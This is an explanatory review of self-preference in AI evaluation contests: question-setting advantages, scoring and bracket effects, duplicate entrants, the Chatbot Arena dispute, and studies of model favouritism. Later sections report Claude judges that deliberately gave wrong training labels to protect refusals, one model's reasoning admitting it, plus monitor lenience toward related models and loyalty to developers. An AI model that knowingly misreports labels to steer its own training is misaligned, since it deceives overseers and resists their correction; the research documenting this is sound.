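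Models may have trouble writing tasks that suit only themselves because they often have the same ideas. Eight of the nine models used puzzles about odd and even numbers without being asked to, and five wrote eight games between them with "vault" in the title. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each wrote a game about diagnosing a cooling system with unreliable instruments. A model has less of an advantage in its own game if its rivals would have written much the same one.

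### Setters who fail their own puzzles

In The Token Games, a puzzle is a program that checks an answer and returns true or false. The opponent has to find an input that makes it return true, and the setter must supply one too. If the setter's input doesn't work, the opponent gets a point. If only the setter's input works, the setter gets the point, and if both work, the round is a draw. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels between 18 entrants, for a total of 12,852 puzzles.

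The setter's own solution failed for 28.2% of the puzzles. In one, GPT-5.5 recalled a 64-digit constant with one digit wrong. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the theory behind a famous equation but made a multiplication error. The failure rate ranged from 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95.0% for Qwen3-Coder, and it depended heavily on how long a model reasoned. GPT-5.5 failed 9.7% of its own puzzles at high effort and 66.4% at low effort. The low-effort version was the fifth-best solver but finished 14th overall because it gave away so many points as a setter.

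A setter can provide a working solution without being able to solve the puzzle from scratch. For example, it can choose a secret word, scramble it in a way that is very hard to reverse, and ask for the original word. The strongest setters often used such scrambling functions, which appeared in 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles. When Henniger and Poesia gave GPT-5.4 its own valid puzzles without its notes, it solved 82.8%. For 14.8%, neither GPT-5.4 nor its opponent found an answer.

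Across all entrants, setters solved 90.0% of their own valid puzzles when they saw them again, while opponents had solved 77.4%. A puzzle is valid only if its setter has already produced a working answer, which is much the same filter as in SKATE, so the 12.6-point difference may not reflect an own-question advantage.

A better measure compares a model's lead on its own puzzles with its lead on puzzles that other models wrote. GPT-5.4 led by 47 points on its own puzzles and by 19 on the rest, but it solved 98.9% of the other models' puzzles, which left almost no room for a bigger lead there. Odds, which the Rasch model also uses, avoid this ceiling. On its own puzzles, GPT-5.4's odds of success were about nine times its opponents' odds, compared with about 23 times the other models' odds on the rest, so by this measure it did relatively worse on its own.

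The same calculation for all 18 entrants, using the published counts, suggests that writing a puzzle raised a model's odds of solving it by about a third on average. That would turn an 80% chance into 84%. Seven entrants did relatively worse on their own puzzles, and the average effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The true advantage is probably smaller, since the calculation doesn't correct for the filter.

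Henniger and Poesia also found no advantage for models from the same developer as the setter. After adjusting for the strength of the setter and the solver, sharing a developer raised the solve rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setters did tend to write different kinds of puzzles. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote all the puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography, but this didn't noticeably help other OpenAI models.

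Setters won by writing puzzles that were hard for models in general, not by finding a particular opponent's weaknesses. Three other solvers attempted the valid puzzles outside the duels, and how often they failed a setter's puzzles had a 0.99 correlation with how many opponents that setter had beaten.

### Strong solvers with easy questions

In The Token Games, models that were good at solving puzzles were usually good at setting them too (correlation 0.81), but setting was much harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of its opponents' valid puzzles but won only 1.8% of its rounds as setter. Its puzzles were almost always valid, but they were too easy.

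Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in League of LLMs. OpenAI's o3-mini came second of eight models in programming but set some of the easiest questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both answering and setting questions. Each model set only five programming questions, so these results are weak evidence for ranking models as setters.

The scoring in League of LLMs gives an uncorrected advantage to models that set hard programming questions. A model doesn't answer its own question, but its seven rivals are marked out of 100, and those marks count towards their averages. If a question is so hard that they score 50 instead of 75, each rival's average over seven questions falls by about 3.6 points, while the setter's stays the same. The mathematics contest avoids this by ranking the answers and giving points by rank, so hard and easy questions give out the same total number of points.

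The contestants in League of LLMs also judge one another's answers, but not their own. In programming, OpenAI's judges gave OpenAI models an average of 79.9 and other models 70.9. Guo and colleagues report this nine-point gap as a possible sign of family preference, but acknowledge that OpenAI's answers may have been better. The published averages imply that judges from other companies also scored OpenAI's answers about seven points higher than the rest, so family preference might explain about two points of the gap.

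### How much does the setter gain?

Setting questions can help a contestant a lot when the rules reward difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro won MathDuels this way, and in The Token Games, ranking the entrants only by their results as setters gives nearly the same order as the full contest. This isn't favouritism, because the models earned those points with a skill the organisers chose to reward.

The evidence that models write questions that particularly suit themselves is much weaker. SKATE's filter could have created the pattern it found, and the advantage in The Token Games is small and uncertain after adjusting for difficulty. Sharing the question-setting also dilutes any advantage, as in Silencer. A setter gains a place in the ranking only if its advantage is larger than its rivals'.

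## Can the scoring rule or the format decide the winner?

A designer can change who wins a contest without changing any verdicts. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 had the higher rating for solving problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher one for writing them. Xu and colleagues weighted the two ratings equally, which put Gemini first. If solving has a weight of *w* and writing has the rest, then

Gemini's lead = (1 − *w*) × (1624 − 1473) − *w* × (2268 − 2214) = 151 − 205*w*

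Gemini leads GPT-5.4 by about 49 points with equal weights, but GPT-5.4 would have won if *w*, the weight on solving, had been above about 0.74. The margins of error for their overall ratings overlap, so even with equal weights it isn't certain that Gemini was better.

GPT-5.4 would have won under any weighting of solving and writing, because it had the highest rating of the 18 entrants for both. The weights mattered more in the middle of the table. Grok 4.20 came 12th with equal weights, but would have come seventh on solving alone and last on writing alone.

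The solving ratings were about 1.5 times as spread out as the writing ratings, so they had more effect on the overall order even though the two were weighted equally. If the organisers had first rescaled both ratings to have the same spread, GPT-5.4 would have needed solving to count for about 81% of the overall score.

### Who writes how many questions

The share of questions that each entrant writes also acts as a weight. If *N* entrants write the same number of questions each, an advantage of *g* points on its own questions raises a model's average by *g*/*N*. A ten-point advantage adds one point when ten entrants write the questions, five when two do, and all ten when the model writes the whole test.

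An advantage that every model shares equally doesn't change the ranking, but a developer that enters three similar models in a ten-model contest supplies three-tenths of the questions. If the ten-point advantage extends to questions written by the same developer's other models, each of the three gains three points overall, while a model that is its developer's only entrant gains one. The newer tests found little sign of such an advantage, so this is more a risk of the format than a known problem.

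### Brackets

In a knockout contest, the designer also decides who plays whom. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. One of them gets a bye straight to the final, and that entrant wins the contest because its opponent there is always the one it beats. For example, if A has the bye, B beats C and then loses to A.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a cycle from the board game Go, involving two versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The "value" version of AlphaGo beat the "policy" version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. We can use these rates to calculate each program's chance of winning a three-way knockout.

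| Program with the bye | Value version wins | Policy version wins | Zen wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Policy version | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| Zen | 28% | 30% | 42% |

Each program is the favourite when it has the bye. Zen has no chance without the bye, because it would have to beat both rivals and it always loses to the policy version.

If there are no cycles and the better entrant always wins, the best entrant wins from any position in the bracket. When results depend partly on chance, position can matter even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B and C are equally good. A wins the contest 60% of the time if it has the bye, but only 36% of the time if B or C has it. If B has the bye, B wins 44% of the time and is the favourite, even though A is stronger.

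In the tournament fixing problem, a designer who knows who would beat whom looks for a bracket that a chosen entrant wins. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a designer with good predictions could check every bracket in a small contest, since eight entrants can form only 315 different brackets.

Cycles may be rare among current language models. In Environment Duels, Jin and colleagues compared each pair of models by how often each one won the other's games. They found no cycles among the 84 possible groups of three, whereas deciding each pairing by coin toss would produce about 21. Claude Opus 5 beat all eight rivals, so it would win any bracket that used those results. A replay might give different results because each comparison uses only 40 attempts per model.

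The format still affected second place. GPT-5.6 Sol was the second-best solver overall, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second in the head-to-head ranking, where a model also gets credit for games its opponent loses. DeepSeek won 92% of its attempts at GPT's games, while GPT won 75% of its attempts at DeepSeek's.

### Extra copies of a task or an entrant

Adding a task that is nearly the same as an existing one effectively doubles the existing task's weight. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 65 and 70. A leads on average, 70 to 67.5. If the designer adds a second, very similar writing task, B leads, 68.3 to 66.7.

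Adding a copy of an entrant can have a similar effect. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. If a second copy of C enters, B's average rises to about 66% because it beats both copies, and A's falls to about 34% because it loses to both. B then appears to be the best although no entrant has improved, so B's developer would benefit from a copy of someone else's entrant.

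Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, have the same weakness. An entrant's rating can rise if more copies of an opponent it beats join the contest, because a single number per entrant can't describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the ratings correctly predicted every pairing, extra copies would make no difference in the long run.

### Ratings that discount copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to solve this problem. Imagine a game in which two players each pick an entrant, or a mix of several, and score according to how likely their pick is to beat the other's. The method looks for an equilibrium, a mix that no other pick can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most even one. An entrant's score is its average result against that mix:

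score of *i* = sum over all *j* of (share of *j* in the mix) × (log odds that *i* beats *j*)

In the three-way cycle, A, B and C each make up a third of the mix, and all three score zero. When the second copy of C enters, the two copies split C's third, and all four entrants still score zero. If one entrant is better than all the rest, the mix contains only that entrant, so weak entrants can't distort the scores.

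The same idea works for tasks, with one player picking an entrant and the other picking tasks the entrant does badly on. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 entrants, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers suggest that programs had seemed better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

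Nash averaging takes the choice of weights away from the organiser, who may have good reasons to care more about some tasks than others. Its scores can also jump after a tiny change in the results. In one of the paper's examples, three entrants stay tied at 0 while one slowly improves, until another suddenly drops to −1.5, a score that means an 18% chance of beating the leader.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models by adding a third player. Two players each pick a model, and the third picks a prompt and scores more when one model's answer is clearly better than the other's. A model's rating is how much the first player would lose by switching from the equilibrium to that model. The paper also changes how the method chooses among equilibria, so that duplicate options together get the weight of one.

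To test this, they started with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies were added, but stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500 were added. The guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies, but they changed the equilibrium ranking only gradually.

However, the only judge in this experiment was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, and Liu and colleagues warn that self-preference could have affected the results. A rating method that ignores copies doesn't correct biased verdicts. It could make them matter more, because the equilibrium gives most of the weight to a small number of prompts that separate the top models, and a few biased verdicts on those prompts could have a large effect.

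A related method doesn't always produce a single winner. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Deviation Ratings* that their ratings stay the same when exact copies enter, for any number of players. When they applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models from different developers tied for first, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because each was especially good at a different task. An organiser who wants one winner would have to decide which tasks matter most.

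Some voting rules offer partial protection. *Ranked Pairs*, which builds a ranking from pairwise results, keeps the same winner when someone adds copies of a candidate to an ordinary election. But when *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight copies to a simulated contest of eight, ranking errors generally rose for the methods it compared.

### Copies that win by luck

A developer can also gain by entering copies of its own model, even when there are no cycles. Each copy faces different opponents and prompts, so one will usually end up with a higher rating than the other by chance. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare this to buying extra lottery tickets. If *n* developers have equally good models and one of them enters *k* copies, its chance of taking first place is

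*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1)

With ten developers, entering three copies raises the chance from 10% to 25%.

Hays and colleagues estimated the effect for Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). They treated the site's published ratings from January 2026 as the models' true abilities and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places when the researchers added a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as coding, where chance plays a bigger part. Models also gained more when many rivals had similar ratings.

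The methods that discount exact copies might not prevent this, because random votes give two identical models slightly different results. Hays and colleagues propose a different rule, You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it.

Suppose two copies of a model happen to score 1490 and 1510. Under the usual rule, the developer's best score is 1510. Under the new rule, the developer keeps the 1510 only if it guessed which copy would be lucky and ranked that copy first. Otherwise, the 1510 falls to 1490. The developer's expected best score is the same as with one copy, apart from the extra entrant's small effect on everyone's ratings.

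The rule works less well if a developer doesn't know which of its models is better. A good model could lose points because the developer ranked a worse one above it. The researchers therefore suggest a version that ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

People judge the contests on Arena, so no model can favour itself as a judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules nevertheless favoured a few large developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

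Their main complaint was that developers could enter unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see how each one scored, and release only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs.

To see how much luck affected the scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. But a developer that can publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

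The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in one passage that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of abilities arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

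Eleven points is a small difference in ability, enough to win 51.6% of the time against an otherwise equal model, but it can matter more in the ranking. Hays and colleagues report that the top model in March 2026 beat the 20th 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about three per place. At that spacing, 11 points would be worth nearly four places.

New votes reduce the advantage only gradually if the test votes still count. If a model's rating was 20 points too high after 2,000 test votes, another 2,000 votes would cut the error to about ten points on average. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, a model's score is "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer tested more than ten versions at once. Hays and colleagues point out that leaving the test votes out of the public ranking would remove this advantage.

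The organisers also denied giving anyone special treatment. They said their testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Such a policy can still help large developers more, because they have more versions to test.

The other major complaint was that some models appeared much more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. More comparisons make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

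LMArena responded that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result might not apply to human votes on the site. The organisers said they show the best models more often to improve the experience for users, whoever made them. When choosing which models appear, their 2025 policy gives the top ten three times the normal weight and new models five times the normal weight until they have 3,000 votes. The policy may benefit users, but it also gives more data to developers that have top models or release new ones often.

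### Can a model choose rules that help it?

Language models could make any of these design choices, but no published experiment seems to have let a model choose a contest's format and then enter it. *NomicLaw* (2025) is named after Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play, but its models write laws for scenarios about regulating AI. In each round, every model proposes a law, then votes for one of the proposals, which can be its own. A winning proposal earns ten points, and a tie earns five.

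However, the models only write laws for the scenarios, while the researchers set the scoring and the voting procedure. Those rules give each model a reason to vote for its own proposal. If three models each vote for their own, they tie and get five points each. A model that switches its vote to a rival gives that rival the win and gets nothing. Votes for a model's own proposal are therefore poor evidence of self-preference, and even worse evidence of how a model would design a contest. A designer could pick the winner in several ways, but we don't know whether a model with that power would use them.

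## Do models tilt contests on purpose?

To tell whether a model tilted a contest on purpose, researchers need to separate three cases.

*Unaware bias* is a judge's preference for text like its own when it hasn't been told who wrote the text. If this causes self-preference, the preference should remain when names are hidden, and it shouldn't depend on what the judge stands to gain.

A model shows *rewarded self-interest* when its prompt gives it a reason to favour itself. SKATE, for example, told models to write questions that rivals would fail. The preference should disappear when researchers remove the reward.

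*Defiant favouritism* means favouring oneself although the prompt asks for an accurate or fair verdict. To show it, researchers need a verdict that the model can tell is wrong and that changes when they change only the model's stake in it. Suppose a judge answered "ten minutes" to the question about a runny egg and its rival answered "six minutes". If the judge picks "six minutes" when nothing depends on the verdict, but "ten minutes" when the loser will be retired, the stake changed its verdict. If it picks its own answer because it thinks ten minutes is right, it has made an ordinary mistake.

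### Voting for relatives in an elimination game

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Each game had seven players with anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, the players talked in private, made speeches to the group and voted one player out. The last two then each made a final speech, and a jury of the five eliminated players chose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best player by a wide margin.

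Murphy then looked at finals between models from different companies, to see whether jurors favoured the finalist from their own:

chance of getting a juror's vote = (average for the finalist's company) + β × (juror from the same company)

The estimate of β was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. For example, an xAI finalist would get about 41% of the votes from other companies' models and 49% from xAI's. Murphy describes the analysis's 3,601 observations as one for each pairing of a juror with a finalist. Each vote would then supply two observations and the total would be even, so 3,601 may be the number of votes instead.

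| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own company's jurors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | +10.2 to +21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to +23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to +17.1 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to +9.1 |
| All others | +3.8 | −6.7 to +14.3 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. It is about three standard errors above Anthropic's, so that difference is probably real. The intervals for Google and xAI are too wide to rank them.

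One friendly juror doesn't change much. In an otherwise even final, the other four jurors split two against two 37.5% of the time, so an extra 8.3 percentage points of support from the fifth raises a finalist's chance of winning by about three points. A company with many models in the game would have more friendly jurors, though, and Murphy notes that the game's skill ratings assume it doesn't matter who the other players are.

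Skill could explain part of the result. The regression adjusts for the average popularity of each company's finalists, but not for differences between models from the same company. OpenAI's models hold the top three places in the ranking. A weak OpenAI model will rarely reach the final if several strong ones are in the same game, so an OpenAI finalist with several other OpenAI models on the jury is likely to be a very good player. Jurors from every company may vote for it more often, and the regression would count that as company preference. This problem should be largest for OpenAI, which also shows the largest effect. Comparing jurors only with others from the same game would remove the problem, since they all judge the same two finalists. Murphy has released the game logs, so other researchers could make this comparison.

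Style could explain much of the rest. Jurors read the finalists' speeches, and a model may be more persuaded by arguments like its own. Models with similar habits may also form alliances more easily early on, and jurors may later reward their allies.

To vote out of loyalty to its company, a juror would have to work out from the messages which finalist came from the same company, because the players' names are hidden. Li and colleagues' teacher models couldn't recognize even their own student models. Eliminated players also gain nothing from the final vote. The result therefore best fits a bias the models are unaware of, though a low-stakes game can't show what they would do if the outcome mattered to them.

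### Choosing between options when one is marked as its own

Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, tests models for a behaviour that a researcher describes. A model writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, plays the user in each one and scores the transcripts. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to 16 models from several developers. In the self-preference test, the model being tested has to choose the best of several poems, pieces of code or research abstracts, one of which is marked as its own work. The options are meant to be about equally good.

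A closer study of four Claude models found that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, which agreed with Anthropic's earlier tests. The ranking of the other three (Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) depended heavily on how much reasoning the evaluating model did.

Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned more, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. With more reasoning, it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, rather than spreading its choices more evenly. Declining is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model would have judged fairly if it had gone ahead.

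The test counts every choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever reason the model gives, so it has no baseline, like any raw count of self-votes. Anthropic's earlier test had a baseline because it measured how much more often a model picked an option once that option was tied to the model's identity. Gupta and colleagues also didn't vary the order of the options. They argue that any effect of order is the same in every experiment, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that models differ a lot in position bias.

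Anthropic made the tool, the evaluator and some of the contestants. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored the transcripts, including its own. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, its scores matched theirs more closely than any other judge's did, with a correlation of 0.86. However, the team had refined the judging prompts partly on Claude models' mistakes. Self-preference in the scoring is a small concern, since it is easy to see which option a model chose. The scenarios are a bigger concern because the examples that guided them came from Sonnet 4, which might make them better at exposing bias in Claude models than in others.

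Another of the team's experiments shows that behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. The researchers gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, one at a time, and tested whether Bloom could tell each instructed model from the same model without the instruction. It could for nine of the ten behaviours. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

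### Grading a relative's bad behaviour

Anthropic also tests whether its models are lenient with one another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the method. Claude grades transcripts in which a model did something unacceptable, such as misleading a user. The prompt attributes each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and the bias is the difference between the scores under the two attributions.

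Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when the prompt named Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for that model and Opus 4.6, and a larger bias for the older Haiku 4.5.

A difference of a tenth of a point would change few verdicts. Anthropic tests for this bias because Claude models that monitor other Claude models could judge them too leniently, which it calls a "collusion risk". But the transcripts all show clearly bad behaviour, and a judge might be more lenient in borderline cases, where the behaviour is easier to excuse.

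Because the transcript stays the same, the difference must come from the label, but it isn't necessarily favouritism. A judge that has a high prior on Claude behaving well might interpret an ambiguous action more charitably.

### Favouring the company that made the model

A model can also favour its developer, which differs from favouring its own text. Suppose Claude writes an essay criticising Anthropic and a rival model writes one praising it. A Claude judge that prefers its own writing will choose the critical essay, while one that prefers its maker will choose the rival's. Unlike preference for a maker, a judge's preference for its own text can work without the company's name or facts about it.

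The largest test, reported in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them. They used 25 prompts, including questions about whether a story was accurate and whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Judge models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company.

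Some stories are worse than others, and some models are kinder to everyone, so the researchers fitted a regression:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × (own company)

The first five terms adjust for general differences, and θ measures how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than those differences predict. The researchers rescaled θ so that 1 would mean the best possible score for every story about the model's own maker and the worst for every other story.

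| Company | θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

xAI's figure equals about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and OpenAI's equals about 0.14. In one of the most extreme answers, Grok 4.3 discussed a post about Grok checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. It advised the user to change nothing and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour.

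Finke and Casper report that each of the four companies with a clear effect had its least partial model in its newest one. The trend is weak, because GPT-5.5 scored only slightly lower than the much older GPT-4o (0.031 versus 0.032), and xAI's newest model tied with another of its models. The newest models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested.

Doubt about whether a story was real may partly explain the effect. A keyword search found such doubts in 22% of Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. However, adjusting for whether a story appeared after a model's training data ended barely changed the results.

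Models from the same seven companies also served as the judges, and their scores didn't depend on whether a story was about their own maker. This makes the main results more trustworthy, but it is weak evidence that the judges were impartial in general. They only rated how favourable an answer was, and it isn't obvious how a judge biased towards its maker could have helped it by changing that score.

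Finke and Casper leave the cause open. A company might have trained its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or accidentally, for instance by training it on employees' writing. The model might also have developed the aim by itself. Only in that last case would it have a goal that nobody gave it. All three causes could produce the same θ.

The bias also depends on how people access the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that four widely used models matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers used the models' programming interfaces, possibly because consumer chatbots have hidden instructions that tell the model what it is. Finke and Casper also used a programming interface but still found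 partiality, so such instructions aren't always necessary for the bias to appear.

The question closest to whether models tilt contests is how they rank AI products. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a review that ChatGPT wrote, cites a study by Dubash and Friedler in which assistants ranked their own company's models about 0.2 places higher than benchmarks predicted. It also cites a smaller study by Conklin that found no consistent self-interest in 26 measurements.

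### Changing a verdict because of its consequences

The best evidence of deliberately wrong verdicts comes from an experiment that involved no contest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

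The researchers then varied what the prompt said would happen to the label. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, so a truthful label would discourage such refusals. In the reversed version, developers would train models not to behave as in the "compliant" transcripts, so a truthful label would protect the refusals. Each judge gave 90 verdicts per version.

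Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time with the standard prompt and 16.7% of the time with the reversed prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have changed the verdicts.

When the researchers let the judges decline to label a transcript, Claude judges mostly declined. But Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 16.7% of the time. Both rates fell to 3.3% or less when the researchers reversed the consequence.

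Judges from other companies rarely gave the wrong label with the standard prompt. The rate was 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so they warn against ranking companies by these figures. Other models might give wrong labels when the transcripts are about something else.

This meets most of the requirements for defiant favouritism, but it is unclear what the judges were favouring. They may have been protecting a related model, future versions of themselves, or the principle that a model should refuse to help with mass surveillance. The model that refused was always Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Claude judges mislabelled a GPT model's refusals just as often, kinship with the refusing model would explain little of the mislabelling.

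### Why a model's stated reasons don't settle it

In its written reasoning, Mythos Preview appeared to admit to answering one of these cases wrongly on purpose. It acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted that this label would teach future models not to refuse, and then answered "compliant". Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution, because what a model writes may not reflect what produced its answer. The reversed prompt is stronger evidence. If the error rate had stayed at 85.6% after the reversal, the written reasoning would not have explained the errors.

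Models can also give innocent reasons for a wrong verdict. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of the transcripts. In the cases the researchers read, judges typically argued that a refusal counted as compliance with a safety rule or a higher authority. That could be an honest misreading of a loose instruction or an excuse for a label the judge already preferred, and the text would look the same either way. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate with the standard prompt from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label.

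A model can also be open about a conflict of interest and still be biased. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes told users that Anthropic had made it and to treat its analysis with scepticism, yet on average it still treated stories about Anthropic more favourably. In Agent Island, jurors explain every vote, but a juror could sincerely call a finalist "more consistent" when its idea of consistency happens to favour related models.

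Bias that models are unaware of is therefore enough to explain most of the self-preference in contests that hide the contestants' names. SKATE's prompt rewarded self-interest, but it didn't clearly make models act on it. Some Claude models will give a label that they judge wrong in their own reasoning, to protect behaviour they were trained to value. No published experiment seems to have shown defiant favouritism, in which a model would do the same to win a contest.

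## How can an organiser detect and reduce the bias?

An organiser can look for bias by checking whether the ranking changes when no model judges itself or answers its own questions. The final ranking alone doesn't show whether the judge was biased, since a fair judge might have chosen the same winner.

### An audit in five steps

1. Hide the contestants' names and have every judge score every contestant, including itself.
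2. Compare each judge's score for itself with the scores that the other judges give it.
3. Recalculate the ranking without self-judgments, then without the questions that a contestant or its relatives wrote.
4. Replace the judge, then the question-setter, changing only one at a time.
5. Report which ranks changed and how uncertain they are.

Suppose three models enter a contest and also judge it, with these invented scores out of 10.

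| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average of all three | 7.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 |
| Average without the self-score | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Each judge gives itself one point more than the other two give it. The panel ranks A and B equal first and C last, with or without the self-scores. But A and B would each win as the only judge, and all three would tie if C were the only judge.

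The panel gets the ranking right only because the three biases are equal. If B gave itself a 7, A would beat it 7.33 to 7.00, and dropping the self-scores would reveal the tie. Even with equal biases, a fourth contestant that deserved a 7 but was not on the panel would finish behind A and B.

Dropping self-scores can cause a new error if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose A and B are equally good, but judge A takes a point off everyone. Its low marks still count in the averages for B and C, but no longer in its own. B gets a 6 from A and a 7 from C, so it averages 6.5, while A gets a 7 from both B and C and averages 7.0. To avoid this, the organiser can compare two contestants using only the judges that wrote neither answer. For A and B that leaves judge C, which gives both a 7. In a larger contest, the organiser can use a formula to estimate each judge's strictness and each contestant's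 quality together from the remaining scores.

Leaving out a contestant's own questions calls for a similar correction for difficulty, like the one in MathDuels.

C gives itself a 7 and its rivals give it a 6, but the audit can't show whether C overrates itself or both rivals underrate it. To find out, the organiser needs an outside reference for at least some of the answers, such as scores from human graders or a program. The evaluator quality baseline can then separate favouritism from ordinary bad judging.

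To estimate the uncertainty in the ranking, the organiser can draw questions at random from the contest, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. Recalculating the ranking for a thousand such samples shows how often each contestant comes first. If A comes first in 60% of the samples and B in 40%, the results don't establish which is better. The organiser should sample whole questions rather than single verdicts, because one confusing question can mislead every judge. This method only measures luck in the choice of questions, so it won't reveal a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

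*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) warns that Elo-style ratings can produce tidy rankings that don't reflect real preferences. An organiser should therefore publish the full grid of results by judge and contestant along with the ratings. It should also repeat the audit whenever the judge changes, since two versions of the same model can differ widely in bias.

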